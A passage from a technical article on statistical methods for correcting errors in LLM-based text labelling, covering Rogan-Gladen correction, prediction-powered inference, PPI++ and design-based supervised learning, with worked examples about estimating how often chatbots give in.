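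The results show that a model isn't always wrong when its label differs from one person's. In the studies with higher human agreement, models matched a person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. More than one label may be defensible for some of the disputed texts, and an accuracy score that counts only one as right would then understate how well the pipeline follows the codebook.

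The first thing to try is a clearer codebook. After the codebook for one of the 14 studies gained better definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models improved too, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. Before rewriting anything, a team should check whether a low kappa or alpha simply reflects a rare label.

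If people still disagree, the team can have more people label the text, as Tamber and colleagues did when there was no clear majority. The team should also report the pipeline's accuracy separately for texts on which people agreed and texts on which they didn't. Removing the disputed texts would raise the measured accuracy, but the pipeline would still have to label similar texts in the rest of the collection.

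*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a share as a range when some texts have no single defensible label. Suppose 12% of all replies clearly give in and another 5% are ambiguous. The share that gives in is 12% if every ambiguous reply counts as "no" and 17% if every one counts as "yes". The study uses disagreement among models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then corrects that estimate with human judgments on a random sample. The basic version assumes that every label on a clear text is right. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9% of the items they all agreed on, so the true share could fall outside the range.

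### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often label texts to test a hypothesis, such as whether one chatbot gives in more often than another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels change the result of such a test. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science studies. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they tested whether a label was significantly more common in one group of texts than in another, first with human labels and then with a model's labels.

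"LLM hacking" is their term for reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They distinguish four kinds of error, and GPT-4o's rates show how common each one is:

| Error | What happens with the model's labels | Rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Type I** | They show a significant difference that the human labels do not. | 26.3% |
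| **Type II** | They miss a significant difference that the human labels show. | 31.7% |
| **Type S** | They show a significant difference in the opposite direction. | 4.3% |
| **Type M** | They show the right direction but the wrong size. | Size off by 40.5% on average |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2 = (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 ≈ 31%

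GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% risk of labels assigned at random.

Even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. On one task involving essays, Baumann and colleagues found that this happened half the time with models and prompts that had an F1 score of 0.93. For example, suppose two chatbots each give in on 100 of their 1,000 replies. A classifier labels every reply correctly except for 100 of the second chatbot's polite refusals, which it labels as giving in. The classifier is 95% accurate, but the second chatbot appears to give in twice as often as the first, and the difference is highly statistically significant.

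If errors are equally common in both groups, they usually make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. With a classifier that finds 80% of the true cases and correctly labels 90% of the rest, a real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7, which is harder to detect in a small collection.

For the 31% figure, Baumann and colleagues counted any change in statistical significance as a wrong conclusion, even if the two estimates were close and fell just on either side of the threshold. When they compared the estimates directly, the model's result differed from the human one by a statistically clear margin in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. The rest could have come from small changes near the threshold. On the other hand, they removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the task may have been easier than it would be in practice. The models are also from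 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The study didn't test labels reviewed by a judge model. Each label came from a single model limited to 20 tokens per answer, which leaves almost no room for a rationale. A judge would reduce the risk if it corrected errors in both groups, but it could also create a false difference if it misread one chatbot's style more often than the other's.

Baumann and colleagues also examined how easily a researcher could get a desired result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. A pipeline with several classifiers and a judge has more settings, which is another reason to choose them before looking at the results.

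They also compared their results with those of the alternative annotator test on five tasks. Models with a higher ρ generally had a lower risk, but passing the test did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its pipeline makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical testing in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

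Let θ be the true share of "yes" texts and p the share that the pipeline labels "yes". The sensitivity q₁ is the share of true "yes" texts that the pipeline finds (its recall), and the specificity q₀ is the share of true "no" texts that it labels "no". The pipeline's "yes" labels come from both groups:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

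Suppose the pipeline labels 20% of the texts "yes", finds 80% of the true cases and correctly labels 90% of the rest:

θ = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14.3%

In 10,000 replies, about 1,429 would truly give in. The pipeline would find 1,143 of them and wrongly add 857 of the other 8,571, for a total of 2,000. The uncorrected count is 40% too high, even though 89% of the labels are right.

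With these rates, the uncorrected share is too high when fewer than a third of the texts are truly "yes" and too low when more than a third are. At exactly a third, the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect pipeline and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as a corrected share of −7% if the same pipeline labelled only 5% of a new collection "yes". A result that far below zero suggests that the error rates don't apply to the new texts.

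### Adding the average human-machine difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total without estimating the two error rates separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the method above. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the basic formula is:

corrected share = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label)

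The first average covers the texts that only the pipeline has labelled, and the second covers the random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the 300 test replies look like this:

| | Pipeline: yes | Pipeline: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: yes** | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| **People: no** | 26 | 231 | 257 |
| **Total** | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The difference is +1 for each of the nine cases the pipeline missed and −1 for each of the 26 it wrongly labelled "yes". The average difference is (9 − 26) / 300, or −5.7 percentage points. If the pipeline labels 20% of the full collection "yes", the corrected share is 20% − 5.7% = 14.3%.

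A refined version called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the pipeline:

corrected share = average human label + λ × (machine average in the full collection − machine average in the human sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if λ is 1, the formula is the same as the basic one. The best value depends on how well the machine labels predict the human ones, and is about 0.52 in this example.

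Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, uses the same idea when some texts have a higher chance of going to a person than others. It replaces each machine label with a corrected one:

corrected label = machine label + (S / π) × (human label − machine label)

Here S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's chance of being chosen for human labelling. A text with a 1-in-50 chance represents 50 texts, so its correction counts 50 times. Individual corrected labels can be far outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is a sound estimate of the true share. In the full method, researchers also use the corrected labels in regressions to compare groups or control for other factors.

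This method lets a team oversample difficult texts without distorting the result. Suppose people label 150 of the 1,920 texts on which two classifiers disagree and 150 of the 8,080 on which they agree. Each checked disagreement then represents about 13 texts, and each checked agreement about 54. The method requires every text to have some chance of selection, so it doesn't work if people label only disagreements.

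### Confidence intervals for the corrected share

An interval for a corrected share has to allow for chance in both the full collection and the human sample. For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues use:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

The pipeline labels n texts, and the human sample contains m₁ true "yes" texts and m₀ true "no" texts. The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. Lee and colleagues also recommend minor adjustments for small samples, which barely change the example below. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for prediction-powered inference.

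The table applies them to 10,000 machine labels and a separate random sample of 300 human labels. The error rates are 80% and 90% as before, and the sample is assumed to match the collection exactly, so that the methods differ only in their precision:

| Method | Estimated share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine labels without correction** | 20.0% | 19.2% to 20.8% |
| **Error-rate correction** | 14.3% | 9.1% to 19.5% |
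| **Basic prediction-powered inference** | 14.3% | 10.4% to 18.1% |
| **PPI++** | 14.3% | 11.1% to 17.4% |
| **Human labels alone** | 14.3% | 10.3% to 18.2% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the true share. Labelling more texts by machine would narrow it further around the wrong value. In simulations with a weaker judge, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

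The error-rate correction is less precise here than using the 300 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the correction is worthwhile, which implies that a pipeline equally accurate on both kinds of text would need to be about 91% accurate to beat human labels at this true share. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

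PPI++ does best in the table, and its interval is as narrow as one from about 470 human labels. Chen and colleagues proved that basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. They also proved that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for a yes-or-no label in this setting. For estimating a single overall share, the 10,000 machine labels add about as much precision as 170 more human labels, which is a useful but modest saving.

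Corrections did less well in Baumann and colleagues' hypothesis tests. Mixing human and machine labels without correction gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time. Design-based supervised learning reduced that rate considerably, and a related method called confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected tests missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of error of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used the models.

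These findings are consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, which is about estimating an average in large samples. Baumann and colleagues tested differences between groups, often with small samples and with models much less accurate than the pipeline in the table. A team should therefore also calculate the interval from its human labels alone, and use the machine labels only if they make the interval clearly narrower.

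### Different groups and changed data

Correcting every group's results with the same error rates can make a comparison between groups less accurate if the pipeline's error rates differ between them. Suppose two chatbots both give in on 14.3% of replies, and the pipeline correctly labels 80% of those replies "yes" for each chatbot. It correctly labels 90% of the first chatbot's other replies but only 80% of the second's, because the second apologises more. The share labelled "yes" is therefore 20.0% for the first chatbot and 28.6% for the second, a false difference of 8.6 points. Applying the first chatbot's error rates to both gives corrected shares of 14.3% and 26.5%, which increases the false difference to 12.2 points.

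*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that dividing by J magnifies such differences in general. In its experiments, judge models marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths questions, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In one biology case, using the same error rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval wrongly excluded the true direction.

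The safest approach is to draw a separate human sample for each group and correct each group's share with labels from that group. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate samples gave intervals that contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor. With two groups, using separate samples can double the human labelling. To justify sharing one sample, a team would have to show that J is similar for both groups, and a small sample can easily fail to detect a difference.

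Data collected later can cause a similar problem. Suppose people label a sample of January's replies, 14.3% of which give in, and the true share rises to 40% by June. If the pipeline's error rates stay the same, it will label 38% of June's replies "yes". The error-rate correction gives the correct share, (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 40%. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts January's average difference of 5.7 points and gives 32.3%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 38%.

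Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, but it works only if the pipeline still makes each kind of mistake as often as it did in January. If the newer chatbots apologise more, or a provider replaces the judge model, the error rates may have changed. The team then needs human labels for a random sample of June's replies. Those labels would also make prediction-powered inference valid again.
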